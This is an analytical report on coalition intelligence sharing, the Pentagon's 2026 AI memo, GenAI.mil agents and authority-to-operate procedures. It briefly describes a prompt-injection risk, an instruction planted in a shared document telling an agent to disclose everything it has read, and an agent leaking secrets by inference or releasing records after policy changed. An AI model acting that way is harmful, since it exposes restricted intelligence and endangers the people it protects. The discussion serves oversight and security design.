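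The military first tried to connect the networks with guards, programs that check each item against a set of rules before letting it across. Guards work well on data in fixed fields, such as an aircraft's position and speed, but badly on Word files and PDFs, where a sensitive sentence can be anywhere. Much of what troops wanted to share was in such files. In 2008, participants at a conference in Qatar concluded that the Americans should stop filtering and move their work on Afghanistan to a network that the coalition could join. General David McKiernan, who commanded the force, endorsed the idea in early 2009. His successor, General Stanley McChrystal, ordered every country to share its data on that network.

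The Afghan Mission Network that followed joined national networks to a common NATO core at a single level of secrecy. Countries kept their own software, and US forces moved their main work from SIPRNet to an American network connected to the core. The countries also had to agree on formats and procedures and, according to RAND, relax security rules based on need to know.

They organized the data around eight kinds of work, including medical evacuation and countering homemade bombs. RAND called sharing data within one of these kinds of work a good intermediate step between need to know and need to share. As with need to know, people get data based on the work they do, but the author does not have to approve each reader or consider their nationality.

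The coalition network made sharing with allies the default. A report on SIPRNet remained US-only until someone released it, while a report on the coalition network was written for the coalition from the start. This also greatly simplified the choice of audience, because there was only one possible group of recipients instead of the 1,023 (2^10 − 1) that ten foreign partners could form.

By 2011, 48 countries were using the network. RAND concluded that it had given them a better picture of the war. This is plausible, but the evidence comes largely from people who built and ran the network, and the study gives no measurements of how much faster warnings traveled or whether fewer soldiers died. The starting date is also uncertain, since Collins dated the first working version to October 2009 and RAND dated it to 2010.

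The network also had drawbacks. In a talk reported by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, a Colonel McMorries recalled that the Conficker computer virus had spread through networks in the region. He and others also had to decide whether to let the Afghan security forces join. A single audience is convenient only while its members trust one another about equally. If the Afghan forces had joined, everyone would have had to write with them in mind or move the more sensitive material elsewhere, which would have started to recreate the separate islands.

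### Mission partner environments and NATO's Maven

The shared network arrived about eight years into the war. According to Federal News Network's *DoD learns important lesson in developing coalition network*, Rear Admiral David Simpson, then a senior official at the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, said the military did not want to wait that long in the next crisis. Its American successor is the mission partner environment, a set of networks and rules for working with allies. NATO has a parallel effort called Federated Mission Networking, according to Wikiwand's *Afghanistan Mission Network*.

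RAND recommended preparing a common network in every region where the United States expects to fight alongside partners, but warned that one design might not suit every region because the partners differ. NATO members already have common secrecy rules, but partners outside the alliance need separate arrangements, such as the framework for protecting exchanged classified information that Moldova and NATO concluded on November 19, 2026 (NATO, 2026).

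NATO has meanwhile bought AI software for its own headquarters. Its communications agency, NCIA, completed the purchase of a NATO version of Palantir's Maven Smart System on March 25, 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (NCIA, 2025). The purchase took six months from defining the requirement, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history. The system includes language models, and NATO's operations command uses it to combine intelligence, choose targets and plan.

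In March 2026 Vice Admiral James Morley told Janes (2026) that NATO was installing Maven in all its operational headquarters. The headquarters in Brunssum, the Netherlands, already had it, and the one in Norfolk, Virginia, was to start in April or May. Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that in November NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise with OpenAI's help.

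Allies can use the same software without having access to the same records. The US military has its own Maven, which can hold NOFORN intelligence, while NATO's version should hold only what members have agreed to give the alliance. An American and a Dutch officer could therefore ask the same question on nearly identical screens and get different answers. Adamowski (2026) reported on November 30, in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, that Poland had signed its own contract for Maven. In *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, Udinmwen (2026) put the contract's value at $300 million. A national system would let Poland use secrets that it does not want to share with the rest of NATO.

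Other European governments are warier. *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026) reported that defense ministries wanted to rely less on Palantir and on American technology generally. Palantir says neither it nor the US government can switch off NATO's Maven, but Germany's armed forces are doing without the software, according to *Palantir versichert Europa* (Seyfferth, 2026).

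Palantir's assurance covers the software but not the American intelligence that goes into it. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week during a dispute over peace talks, which did not require turning off any Ukrainian computers. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) says that allies are reassessing their intelligence needs and becoming more autonomous.

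### Three records and a British officer

Return to the missile launchers, and suppose an AI agent in a combined headquarters has access to three American records.

- A satellite report counts six launchers at the port. It is marked REL TO USA, GBR.
- A shipping report expects a cargo ship to dock there on Wednesday. It is also marked REL TO USA, GBR.
- The port manager's report reveals that four launchers are decoys and that crews will load the real ones on Thursday. It is marked NOFORN.

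A British officer asks the agent for a summary of what is known about the launchers. The headquarters could apply one of three rules.

**The answer takes the strictest marking of any record the agent read.** The agent reads all three records, so its summary is NOFORN and the British officer gets nothing. This leaves the officer worse off than without the agent, when they could have opened two of the records directly. The rule is quick to apply and reveals little, although a refusal suggests that the Americans are withholding something.

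The rule also becomes less useful as the agent reads more. If one record in ten is NOFORN and the agent picks records independently of their markings, the chance that an answer based on n records can go to Britain is 0.9^n. That is 73% for three records, 12% for 20 and 0.5% for 50. An agent that reads as widely as its supporters want could almost never answer an ally.

The headquarters could relax the rule by having the agent mark each sentence by source and show the British officer only the releasable ones. But the third record can still influence those sentences. An agent that has read about Thursday might put the ship's arrival first, or advise the officer to photograph the port by the end of Wednesday. ODNI's guidance restricts intelligence that reveals secret collection "either directly or by inference", and it would be hard for a filter to spot an inference that depends on the order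 of two true sentences. An attacker could also plant an instruction in a document from any country on the network, telling the agent to include everything it has read.

**The agent never reads the third record.** Before it searches, the system limits the agent to records the British officer may see. The answer arrives at once, and the agent cannot leak the manager's report because it doesn't have it. But the agent tells the officer only that there are six launchers and a ship is coming. This is accurate but badly misleading. Britain might send aircraft to watch six launchers when only two matter. An American colleague asking the same question learns about the decoys, so the two staffs start planning from different facts, much as they did on separate networks in Afghanistan.

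This rule works only if the agent knows who the answer is for. If the American colleague asks the question and pastes the reply into a message to the British officer, the agent won't have applied the limit. The headquarters could make every user choose an audience before asking, and clear the agent's memory whenever the audience changes. It would also have to watch for releasable records that reveal something unreleasable when combined.

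**A disclosure officer reviews the answer.** The agent reads everything and drafts a summary, and an authorized American checks it before the British officer sees it. This can produce the best answer. The reviewer might strike out the mention of Thursday, ask the CIA to approve the tearline about decoys, and send the British officer a summary that is safe and roughly right. If the manager's report had come from a third country's intelligence service, ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* would forbid passing it on without that country's consent.

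Review can cause delay. If the CIA took the seven working days allowed for a routine request, the ship would have sailed before it answered. ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* provides a separate route for emergencies, but someone has to recognize the emergency. Review also needs staff. If each answer takes ten minutes to check, 300 questions a day would take 50 hours, which is full-time work for more than six reviewers.

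Disclosure officers are already scarce. GAO found that the Navy was short an estimated 126 full-time staff for this work, and that six of the ten organizations surveyed had missed review deadlines. Some officers in the field move to another post just as they become proficient. An officer may lack the clearance to learn why a request has stalled, and someone reviewing an agent's answer might likewise not be allowed to read the record it came from. Overworked reviewers would also let some secrets through.

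For most questions, the second rule seems the best default, because a wrong release, unlike an incomplete answer, can't be corrected. The headquarters could reduce the rule's main weakness by running another agent on the American side that reads all three records but reports only to a disclosure officer. When the British officer asked about the launchers, that agent would alert the disclosure officer that a NOFORN record contradicted the answer. Reviewers would spend their time on the few questions where withholding a record does real harm. But the British officer would still act on the misleading answer until someone dealt with the alert.

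### Automating release decisions

In SOSi's *How AI is Transforming Coalition Operations* (2025), Michael McKeon, who manages technology for the mission partner environment in the Indo-Pacific, calls manual classification review "not sustainable" in coalitions. He proposes AI that would classify information and distribute it to the right partners. SOSi is a contractor in this field, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

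NATO officials have been more concerned about the lack of rules for sharing intelligence. Major General Paul Lynch, the alliance's deputy intelligence chief, said in May 2026 that its 32 members were sharing commercially produced intelligence, such as satellite images, through exceptions and workarounds. He called for new classification guides and releasability rules (Wentling, 2026, *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*).

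Lynch thought AI made sharing "significantly more complex", because allies would also need to know which model had processed the data, what it was trained on and how confident it had to be. He wanted one common AI model and interface for NATO and its commercial and national partners. That would help allies judge each other's results, but the American and British officers in the port example could use the same model and still disagree about the decoys.

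Directive 403 limits automation by treating decisions on disclosure and release as "inherently" governmental. Agencies may delegate them only to government officials, which excludes contractors and presumably AI agents. An agent that sends Britain a report already marked for release there is arguably carrying out an official's decision, but if it rewrites the manager's report as a tearline and sends that, it is making a new decision. Software could still draft the tearline for an official to approve.

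An AI agent could also search for precedents. One official estimated to GAO that over 70% of the cases in its study continued existing sales, so an officer could approve them under existing policy. The Army, Navy and Air Force keep separate databases, and an officer in one service may have to ask a colleague in another about its policies. The Pentagon is considering a common system, which an agent could search in seconds, though some officials worry about the security risk of storing so many sensitive policies together.

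The main objection to going further is that release requires a political judgment about the partner as well as a technical judgment about the record. State Department officials told GAO that speeding up the process is potentially dangerous because it is hard to do without sacrificing the integrity of the process. ODNI's criteria support this concern, since they require officials to consider whether sharing serves US foreign policy, whether the country will give something in return and whether sharing could damage relations. Officials also generally may not release intelligence about the recipient's own country.

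Suppose a fourth record shows that a British company sold parts for the launchers. Software could detect the company's nationality and block the release. But the United States might want Britain to know, perhaps through the ambassador after a trade negotiation ends. That decision depends on what the two governments want from each other at the time, which the record's markings don't show. Someone also has to be accountable for the decision if Britain takes offense.

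The objection is weaker for routine cases, because officials can make the political judgment in advance. The Pentagon already writes policies on how to handle particular technologies for groups of countries before any of them asks. The response to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine also suggests that much of the usual delay isn't spent on careful thought. Reviews that would normally take a year took weeks, and some took hours. Staff worked overtime and put other work aside, and the president's decision to help Ukraine had already settled the hardest question.

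Software therefore seems suited to applying a narrow standing rule, such as "release satellite images of this port to Britain". But the rule could outlast the policy behind it. If relations with a partner worsened overnight, a disclosure officer who had read the news might hold the next request and ask for instructions, while an agent would keep releasing records until someone changed the rule. Officials would need a way to suspend all automatic releases to a country at once.

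## The Pentagon's January 2026 order to speed up AI and open its data

American offices also keep records from one another. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page memo meant to make that harder inside the Pentagon. The Department of War (2026) issued the memo as its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. In it, Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" force and ordered any office that refused to share data with the Pentagon's AI staff to justify the refusal within one week.

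Hegseth explained his reasons that month in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes him as saying that too much of the department's data was "stranded" in separate databases, and that "data hoarding is now a national security risk". The 9/11 Commission had made a similar complaint in 2004 on behalf of human analysts, whereas Hegseth wanted to open the data to AI.

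### Catalogs, requests and refusals

In the memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to enforce the department's "data decrees" of May 2021. The decrees had ordered its components (the services, commands and agencies) to treat data as a shared resource and list it in catalogs. Each component had 30 days, until February 8, to hand over its current catalog. The catalogs had to cover every classification level and describe how to connect to each system. The under secretary for intelligence had the same 30 days to arrange similar access to intelligence data.

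A catalog shows only that data exists, but the AI office may now "direct release" of any of the department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose. If a component denies a request from the AI office, it must justify the denial within seven days to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael then resolves the problem or passes it to the deputy secretary.

Suppose a Navy office holds secret repair records for submarine pumps, and the AI office wants them for an agent that predicts which spare parts the fleet will need. The Navy office objects because the repair dates show which submarines cannot sail. Before the memo, the Navy office could refuse, and the AI office had to find someone senior enough to overrule it. Now the Navy office has to write to Michael within a week. He might order it to release the records without the submarines' names, which would probably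 satisfy both sides. Presumably he may also agree with the refusal, though the memo doesn't mention this.

The burden of proof has therefore moved from the person asking for data to the person refusing it. Directive 501 had already made this change for intelligence, but it requires a steward to give specific facts and sends disputes through boards at both agencies. The memo sets no standard for a good justification. It also has Michael rule first on disputes, although he has an interest in the outcome. He oversees the AI office, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*.

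The memo also makes releasing data the safer choice now for a cautious official. Refusing requires a written explanation to a superior whom the secretary has told to move fast, while releasing the data requires no explanation. The AI office must rank AI projects by speed and impact and report every month, but the memo does not require anyone to count records released by mistake. The seven-day rule applies only to denials, so an office that keeps asking for more details may never have to justify withholding the data.

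### The limits that remain

The AI office has authority only over the Pentagon's own data, so it cannot order the CIA or the State Department to share their data. Users must still have clearances, and any release must be "consistent with security guidelines". The 2009 order on classified information, including its need-to-know rule, still applies.

The memo's effect depends heavily on what counts as a valid purpose, which can be much broader than a need to know specific information. Predicting demand for spare parts, for example, is a valid purpose that could cover every repair record the Navy has. The memo also does not settle whether an agent may read records that its user would never have had a reason to open.

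Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under Michael and can waive "non-statutory requirements" that slow down AI. The memo's list of blockers includes limits on data sharing, testing, contracting and authority to operate (the formal permission to run a system on a government network). Officials must weigh the risks "as if we were at war".

The board cannot waive statutes such as FISA, the surveillance law. Taken literally, "non-statutory" would include the president's executive orders, but a Pentagon board presumably cannot override those. The Pentagon's own rules are the most exposed to waivers.

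Congress has asked for both speed and oversight. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that both armed services committees put AI provisions into their versions of the fiscal 2026 defense bill. The provisions directed the secretary to adopt commercial AI, write rules for governing it, and set up teams to assess the models. The board could not waive any of these duties that became law.

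None of the board's decisions appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell which rules it has waived or for whom. A waiver for one project could remove a protection that another office relies on, and that office's informants or sailors would bear the risk.

Few staff are in a position to notice such problems. GAO, Congress's auditors, found that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

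The January memo promised "single accountable leaders" for its main projects, but it has also become harder to find out who is responsible for the AI programs. After President Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's redesigned website names only its chief, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven targeting system.

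### New models and "any lawful use"

Hegseth wanted the AI office to arrange for troops to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and this is to be a primary criterion in choosing suppliers. In January he also said that xAI's Grok would join GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, "later this month". It arrived on August 31, along with OpenAI's ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Grok was about seven months late, even though the department had a board for removing barriers.

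The memo also gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts this language cannot impose its own limits on lawful military uses. The eight companies that agreed in May to supply AI for classified networks accepted "lawful operational use", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. The Air Force then adopted a strategy that gives priority to suppliers whose models it can use for any lawful purpose, on the grounds that US law rather than company policy should govern military AI (Department of the Air Force, 2026).

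Anthropic refused similar terms, which ended a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. In August a federal district judge called the Pentagon's actions against the company "illegal and baseless", but the litigation continued. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October brief in which a bipartisan group of 17 warned that an appeals court's ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

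The clause removes one outside check on what an agent does with data, though it doesn't give any agent access to that data. Most of the remaining checks are the department's own, and the memo tells officials to loosen some of those too.

### GenAI.mil and the agents

Hegseth listed seven "pace-setting" projects and wanted a first demonstration of each within six months. One is GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Michael counted 80,000 AI users that month and 1.5 million people on the platform by June, and that all five armed services within the department have made GenAI.mil their preferred system.

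In May, CDO Magazine (2026) reported official figures of 1.3 million users, more than 57 million prompts and more than 870,000 agent sessions. The number of users is more impressive than their usage, which averages about 44 prompts and less than one agent session per user since the launch.

The number of agents has grown too. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), given to a House subcommittee in mid-May, says the platform had deployed over 60,000, and *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports more than 100,000 in July. Staff can build an agent by describing it in ordinary language, using a tool for unclassified work that Kelly (2026), a Google vice president, announced in March.

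The more ambitious Agent Network project covers agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). Stanley told Congress that the military's Indo-Pacific Command was helping to lead the project and that his office was providing money and technical help. The project's first demonstration was due by July 9, but no result appears to be public. US European Command is working on a similar effort with the AI office.

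Agents like these would need unusually wide access. Advice on moving a ship might depend on records of fuel stocks, repairs, enemy positions and the weather, which belong to different offices. Two of the other projects, Open Arsenal and Project Grant, are meant to break down barriers between military data and intelligence data. Stanley refers to those barriers by the two titles of the US Code that govern the military and intelligence, so some may rest on statutes that the board cannot waive.

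### The War Data Platform

On the day Hegseth signed his memo, the deputy secretary ordered the department to split up Advana, a data store that began as a tool for the Pentagon's accountants. Under the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), Advana's core became the War Data Platform, which is supposed to give agents and other software standardized access to data across the department.

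By August the platform drew on more than 700 data sources, according to DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026). Accenture Federal Services had won a contract worth up to $821 million over five years to connect them. The plans include secure routes between networks and more capacity for classified data.

*Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026), a Pentagon presentation from the Defense Standardization Program, shows why someone would want to connect an agent to this data. In its hypothetical example, an engineer is checking a standard for testing microcircuits. GenAI.mil alone can summarize the standard. If GenAI.mil were connected to the War Data Platform, the engineer could ask what the presentation calls a "visionary question": which microcircuits bought in the last two years had failed the heat test, who supplied them and which alternatives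 did better.

The Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026), published in May, shows that the department had loosely controlled its older platform, Advana. It found no data-sharing agreement for 78 of 387 non-financial systems that fed the platform. Such agreements record who is responsible for the data and can set limits on its use, so without one an agent may have no written limits to follow.

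The auditors also checked the access forms of 29 users with special powers over the data connections and found that 26 did not have forms that properly supported that access. Fourteen forms for contractors had expired, one in May 2019. The access policy included no regular check of whether ordinary users still had a need to know. Anyone who logged in occasionally could keep an account indefinitely.

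The AI office disputed much of this. It said the forms were four years old and that it had since automated the process. It also said that officials controlled access to each of more than 2,000 categories of data. The auditors rated the platform's least-privilege control as effective. They finished their work in November 2025, before the memo, so their findings do not cover its effects. The Department of War has reported a clean outside opinion on the platform's controls over financial reporting.

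The AI office refused to write the 78 missing agreements because it wanted to make such agreements rare and come as close as possible to sharing with "any authorized user for any authorized purpose". The WMD Commission proposed roughly the same thing for intelligence in 2005. Sharing this widely makes the initial decision to authorize someone much more important, which is risky for an office that could not produce proper forms for most of its most powerful users.

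Refusals were also probably not the main obstacle to sharing data. DefenseScoop reports that many senior staff left the AI office in early 2025, and that the department shelved a planned successor contract for Advana that July. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute, asked why earlier contracts had not already produced an integrated set of data. He stressed that AI needs data that someone has properly labeled and checked. Even if the Navy is ordered to release its pump records, someone will still have to correct the errors in them.

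As for the component catalogs due in February, the department does not seem to have published how many arrived or how complete they were.

### The argument from competition

Hegseth called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. He didn't estimate either risk, so his claim depends on an argument about rivals, above all China.

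The strongest argument for the order starts from the fact that a better model gives only a temporary lead, because a rival can build a similar one. But the United States has records from two decades of military and intelligence operations, which Hegseth thinks no other military can replicate. Using agents with these records in the field will produce more data and reveal the agents' faults, so the side that starts earlier can also improve its agents earlier. A delay could therefore set the military back by more than the months lost. Soldiers could die in a later war because an office refused a request for data, without ever knowing about the refusal.

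Annett and Giordano of the National Defense University write that rivals are pursuing "intelligentized warfare", in which AI is used in every part of military operations. The idea is central to Chinese military doctrine. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted Meta's Llama model to answer military questions. According to ExecutiveGov, Greg Ryckman of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that the United States was still ahead in technology but that adversaries were closing the gap with better tools for collecting intelligence.

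Supporters' best American example is the Iran war. Stanley told Congress that Maven and the War Data Platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut the time to coordinate targeting in the region from weeks to hours. His staff met requests for commercial data in less than 24 hours. However, Stanley runs these programs, and his statement included no figures on mistaken strikes.

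The evidence on China is too weak to support the argument. A research model and a doctrine do not show how many Chinese units use agents, or whether Chinese offices share data with each other more willingly than American ones. Stanley's own testimony also counts against the argument. He said that US forces "excel at adoption and fielding" and that their adversaries had to compete by controlling the means of producing AI, and he cited experts' estimates that the Chinese state had invested upwards of $150–300 billion in energy and computing for AI. If he is right, the department's most urgent need is computing power, which opening more records does not provide.

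The claim that early use leads to faster improvement is plausible, but only if the data is good. If an agent learns from wrong stock figures, early use means it gives wrong advice sooner. The inspector general found that Advana had no general checks on whether incoming non-financial data was accurate and complete.

The weakest step in the argument is from fast deployment to wide permissions. The Pentagon can install a new model within 30 days without giving it access to any more records. GenAI.mil gained well over a million users in about six months while working largely from documents that users uploaded, plus the web. Answering the microcircuit question requires wider access, but only to purchasing, testing and supplier records. The Pentagon could deploy an agent with access to those records just as quickly as one that could also read submarine repair dates.

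Hegseth's sentence compares moving fast with moving slowly, but when someone requests data for an agent, the choice is usually between a fast agent with narrow access and a fast agent with wide access. Wide access has to make the agent useful enough to justify the extra harm it could do if someone took it over.

If American operational data is valuable because no other military has it, China has a strong reason to steal it, and an agent with access to 700 sources would be a good target. Annett and Giordano warn that adversaries can also corrupt data and manipulate models. A spy who made missile stocks look fuller than they were might do more damage than one who copied the figures.

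The memo's claim about imperfect alignment is reasonable for jobs like processing travel forms, where an agent's mistake might waste an hour of someone's time. The same tolerance for error makes no sense for an agent that proposes targets, because its mistakes can get people killed. The department seems to accept this in other settings. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Michael said the military is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk. The department could also set levels of data access according to risk.

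### Restrictions that add up

Supporters of the memo can reply that each restriction looks reasonable on its own, but together they stop anything from reaching the troops. Suppose a new agent needs 12 approvals, and each has a 90% chance of coming through on time. If the approvals are independent, the chance that all 12 come through on time is 0.9^12, or about 28%. Each office approves nearly everything on time, so no single office is responsible for the delay.

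This is a serious point, and it is why outside experts welcomed parts of the memo. Mike Brown, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he was "very enthused" about the combined reforms. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, liked the idea of treating AI as something that runs through every system, like electricity, and expected the AI office to focus on data. But he wanted to know how the military would check that an AI system's results were accurate enough to act on.

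The reply justifies giving someone the power to look at all 12 approvals together. The Barrier Removal Board could do this, and could then run reviews at the same time instead of one after another, or drop redundant ones. Neither change requires giving the agent more data.

Permissions add up in the same way. If an agent gains access to 50 databases, and each grant independently adds a 1% chance of a serious leak, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Each office that released its data could correctly say that the risk from its own release was small. The memo created a monthly board to look for accumulated barriers, but it assigned nobody to add up what each agent can see.

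## Who accepts the risk: authority to operate for AI agents

Hegseth's January 2026 memo assigned nobody to add up what each AI agent can see. But before a system runs on a government network, an authorizing official has to weigh its risks as a whole and formally accept the security risk of running it. The written permission the official signs is called an authority to operate.

### From a new system to a signature

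NIST, the US standards agency, wrote the procedure that most federal agencies follow. In the Navy example, an agent would read secret repair records and predict which submarine pump parts the fleet will need. The office that wants the agent first rates how much harm would follow if an outsider read the records, someone secretly changed them, or the system stopped working. Repair dates show which submarines cannot sail, so a leak could endanger a crew, and the office rates that harm as high. If the agent stopped working for a day, staff would order parts the way they do now, so the office rates that harm as low.

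These ratings determine how strict the safeguards must be. The office chooses safeguards from a NIST catalog, which includes login checks, encryption, activity logs and limits on where a program can send data. An assessor then tests whether the safeguards work, for example by trying an expired account or asking the agent for a file that the user isn't allowed to open.

Assessors nearly always find a weakness. For example, the logs might record every file the agent opened but not what it wrote in its answers, so nobody could work out later who had learned a submarine's repair dates. The office can fix this before the agent starts work or promise to fix it by a certain date. The authorizing official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. They might approve the agent for 20 users and six months, on condition that it cannot send email. A Pentagon approval can last up to three years,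 and the office is supposed to watch for new weaknesses during that time.

### Who signs

The Intelligence Community (2008) set out its own version of the procedure in Directive 503. Under the 2008 text, an authorizing official must be a government employee and should normally be the agency's chief information officer. The official must explain each decision and any conditions in writing, and cannot also run the tests. The official answers to the head of the agency, who keeps ultimate responsibility.

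An authorizing official may let a deputy sign an agent's authority to operate only if a breach would do low or moderate harm. Harm is high if it could include deaths or life-threatening injuries, so an agent that can read informants' names needs the authorizing official's own signature.

The main goal of Directive 503 is to protect an agency's ability to do its work, which includes sharing information. It warns that very high security can be too expensive or get in the way of essential operations, so these officials would be neglecting part of their job if they refused every risky system.

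The official who signs the authorization approves a system for a level of security in a particular environment, such as secret data on SIPRNet. Someone else still has to decide which secret records the agent needs to read. Otherwise, approval to handle secret data can easily become access to most of the secrets on the network.

### Relying on another office's work

Reciprocity means that one office accepts another's security work instead of repeating it. Under Directive 503, if the NSA has tested a translation tool, the CIA must accept the results and may test only what differs in its own setup. The CIA's authorizing official still decides whether to run the tool. If Australia, Britain, Canada or New Zealand approves one of its own systems that holds American intelligence, US agencies must accept that approval too.

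The directive states that on connected networks "the risk accepted by one element is effectively accepted by all". An authorizing official who thinks another agency has accepted too much risk can complain to the intelligence agencies' joint CIO. The CIO tries to mediate and, if that fails, makes recommendations to the agency heads.

The military services rely on each other less. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that the Air Force has certified to predict faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, its testers would start again and would not have to read the Air Force's evidence. The Army also requires separate assessments for its office networks and for computers in the field.

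Products therefore gain approvals one by one. ExecutiveBiz's *Ask Sage Secures IL5 Provisional Authorization From DISA* reports that the AI platform Ask Sage has approval from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, as well as from the Army, the Air Force and the Space Force. A service can also refuse a tool that others use, as the Army did in April 2025 when it blocked the chatbot NIPRGPT over "cybersecurity and data governance". About 700,000 people across the Pentagon used NIPRGPT before it closed that December (SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*).

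### The Pentagon's new framework

In September 2025 the Department of War announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its version of the NIST procedure. Officials had spent months promising to "blow up" the old one, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. They complained that it relied on checklists and manual work, and that each assessment showed a system's security at only one moment.

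The new framework has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Automatic monitoring begins when a system goes into use, and dashboards show threats as they appear. The framework's ten principles include automation, reciprocity and a constant authority to operate. In *Understanding the DoD’s New Cyber Security Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)*, Price (2025) argues that the key to making the framework work was already in NIST's guidance, which covers risk to the whole organization and its missions as well as to individual systems.

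The change was still under way in 2026, when Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's CIO, said the department was "already moving out on overhauling" its risk framework and approvals, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. AFCEA reported that the overhaul was part of a 12-to-18-month reorganization of the CIO's office. In July the Department of War still listed the old framework's instruction in its online policy library. An official who approved an agent in 2026 may therefore have followed the old rules.

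### Following GenAI.mil's approval

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Gemini for Government, Google's AI service for agencies, as its first product. Google Cloud (2025) announced that the service would run there at Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified data. The Department of War said it had certified all the tools on the platform for that level. A week later, DefenseScoop reported that staff had no comprehensive guide or formal training, only a ban on uploading personal data.

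In March 2026 the platform gained Agent Designer, Google's tool for building agents. The Department of War promised in *Launch of Agent Designer* that these agents could "ingest various data sources" and that staff could share them with their teams "for immediate deployment". In less than five weeks, users built over 103,000 agents and ran more than 1.1 million sessions with them (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026)). Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reported that the agents had authority to operate at Level 5.

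No official could have examined all 103,000 agents individually, since at one hour each that would take one person about 50 years of full-time work. Presumably each agent inherited the platform's approval. That is reasonable for an agent that turns notes into a memo, but users can also build agents that do things no assessor tested.

Google's documentation makes it harder to tell what the approval covered. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government*, which the company last reviewed on September 24, 2026, lists Agent Designer as authorized under the civilian government's strictest cloud standard but under review by DISA for the Pentagon's Level 4, which is less strict than Level 5. Level 5 approval was also pending for connectors that fetch data live from services such as email and online drives.

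This guidance is for government customers in general and does not mention GenAI.mil, so it does not show that the Pentagon's agents lacked approval. An authorizing official may have accepted the risk for GenAI.mil separately, or the Pentagon may use a different version of the product.

Google also lists unapproved features that customers cannot turn off, and recommends training staff not to use them. Under least privilege, staff would not have permission to use these features, so security would not depend on three million people remembering their training.

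The department does not appear to have published GenAI.mil's authorization, its conditions or the name of the official who signed it. Outsiders cannot tell whether that official knowingly approved a tool for making agents, or approved a chatbot before the department added that tool three months later.

The department added ChatGPT more gradually. In June, OpenAI expected it to arrive in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. It opened on August 31. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, described months of security testing before the launch. Vincent quotes the department's plan to start with core functions and have other features "sequenced over time". A staged launch gives an official a chance to consider each feature before users get it, although the department has not said whether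 anyone signs off again at each stage.

### Why agents fit the procedure badly

An assessment is useful only if people use roughly the system the assessor tested. An agent's model may be out of date by the time the agent is approved. Courtney reports that approvals in the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said they can take two years. If a supplier updates its model every month and approval takes four months, the version the assessor tested is four updates old when the official signs. GenAI.mil received Gemini 3.1 Pro eight weeks after commercial customers did, which is faster than those approvals but nearly twice the 30 days Hegseth wants.

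An agent may also give different responses to the same request. Suppose the pump agent reveals a repair date to the wrong person in one session out of 1,000. An assessor who ran 100 test sessions would have about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of seeing no leak. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000, the assessor would need about 3,000 sessions without a leak. Even at one in 1,000, the 1.1 million sessions that GenAI.mil's agents ran in five weeks would include about 1,100 leaks. When the supplier updates the model, the earlier tests provide little evidence about the new version.

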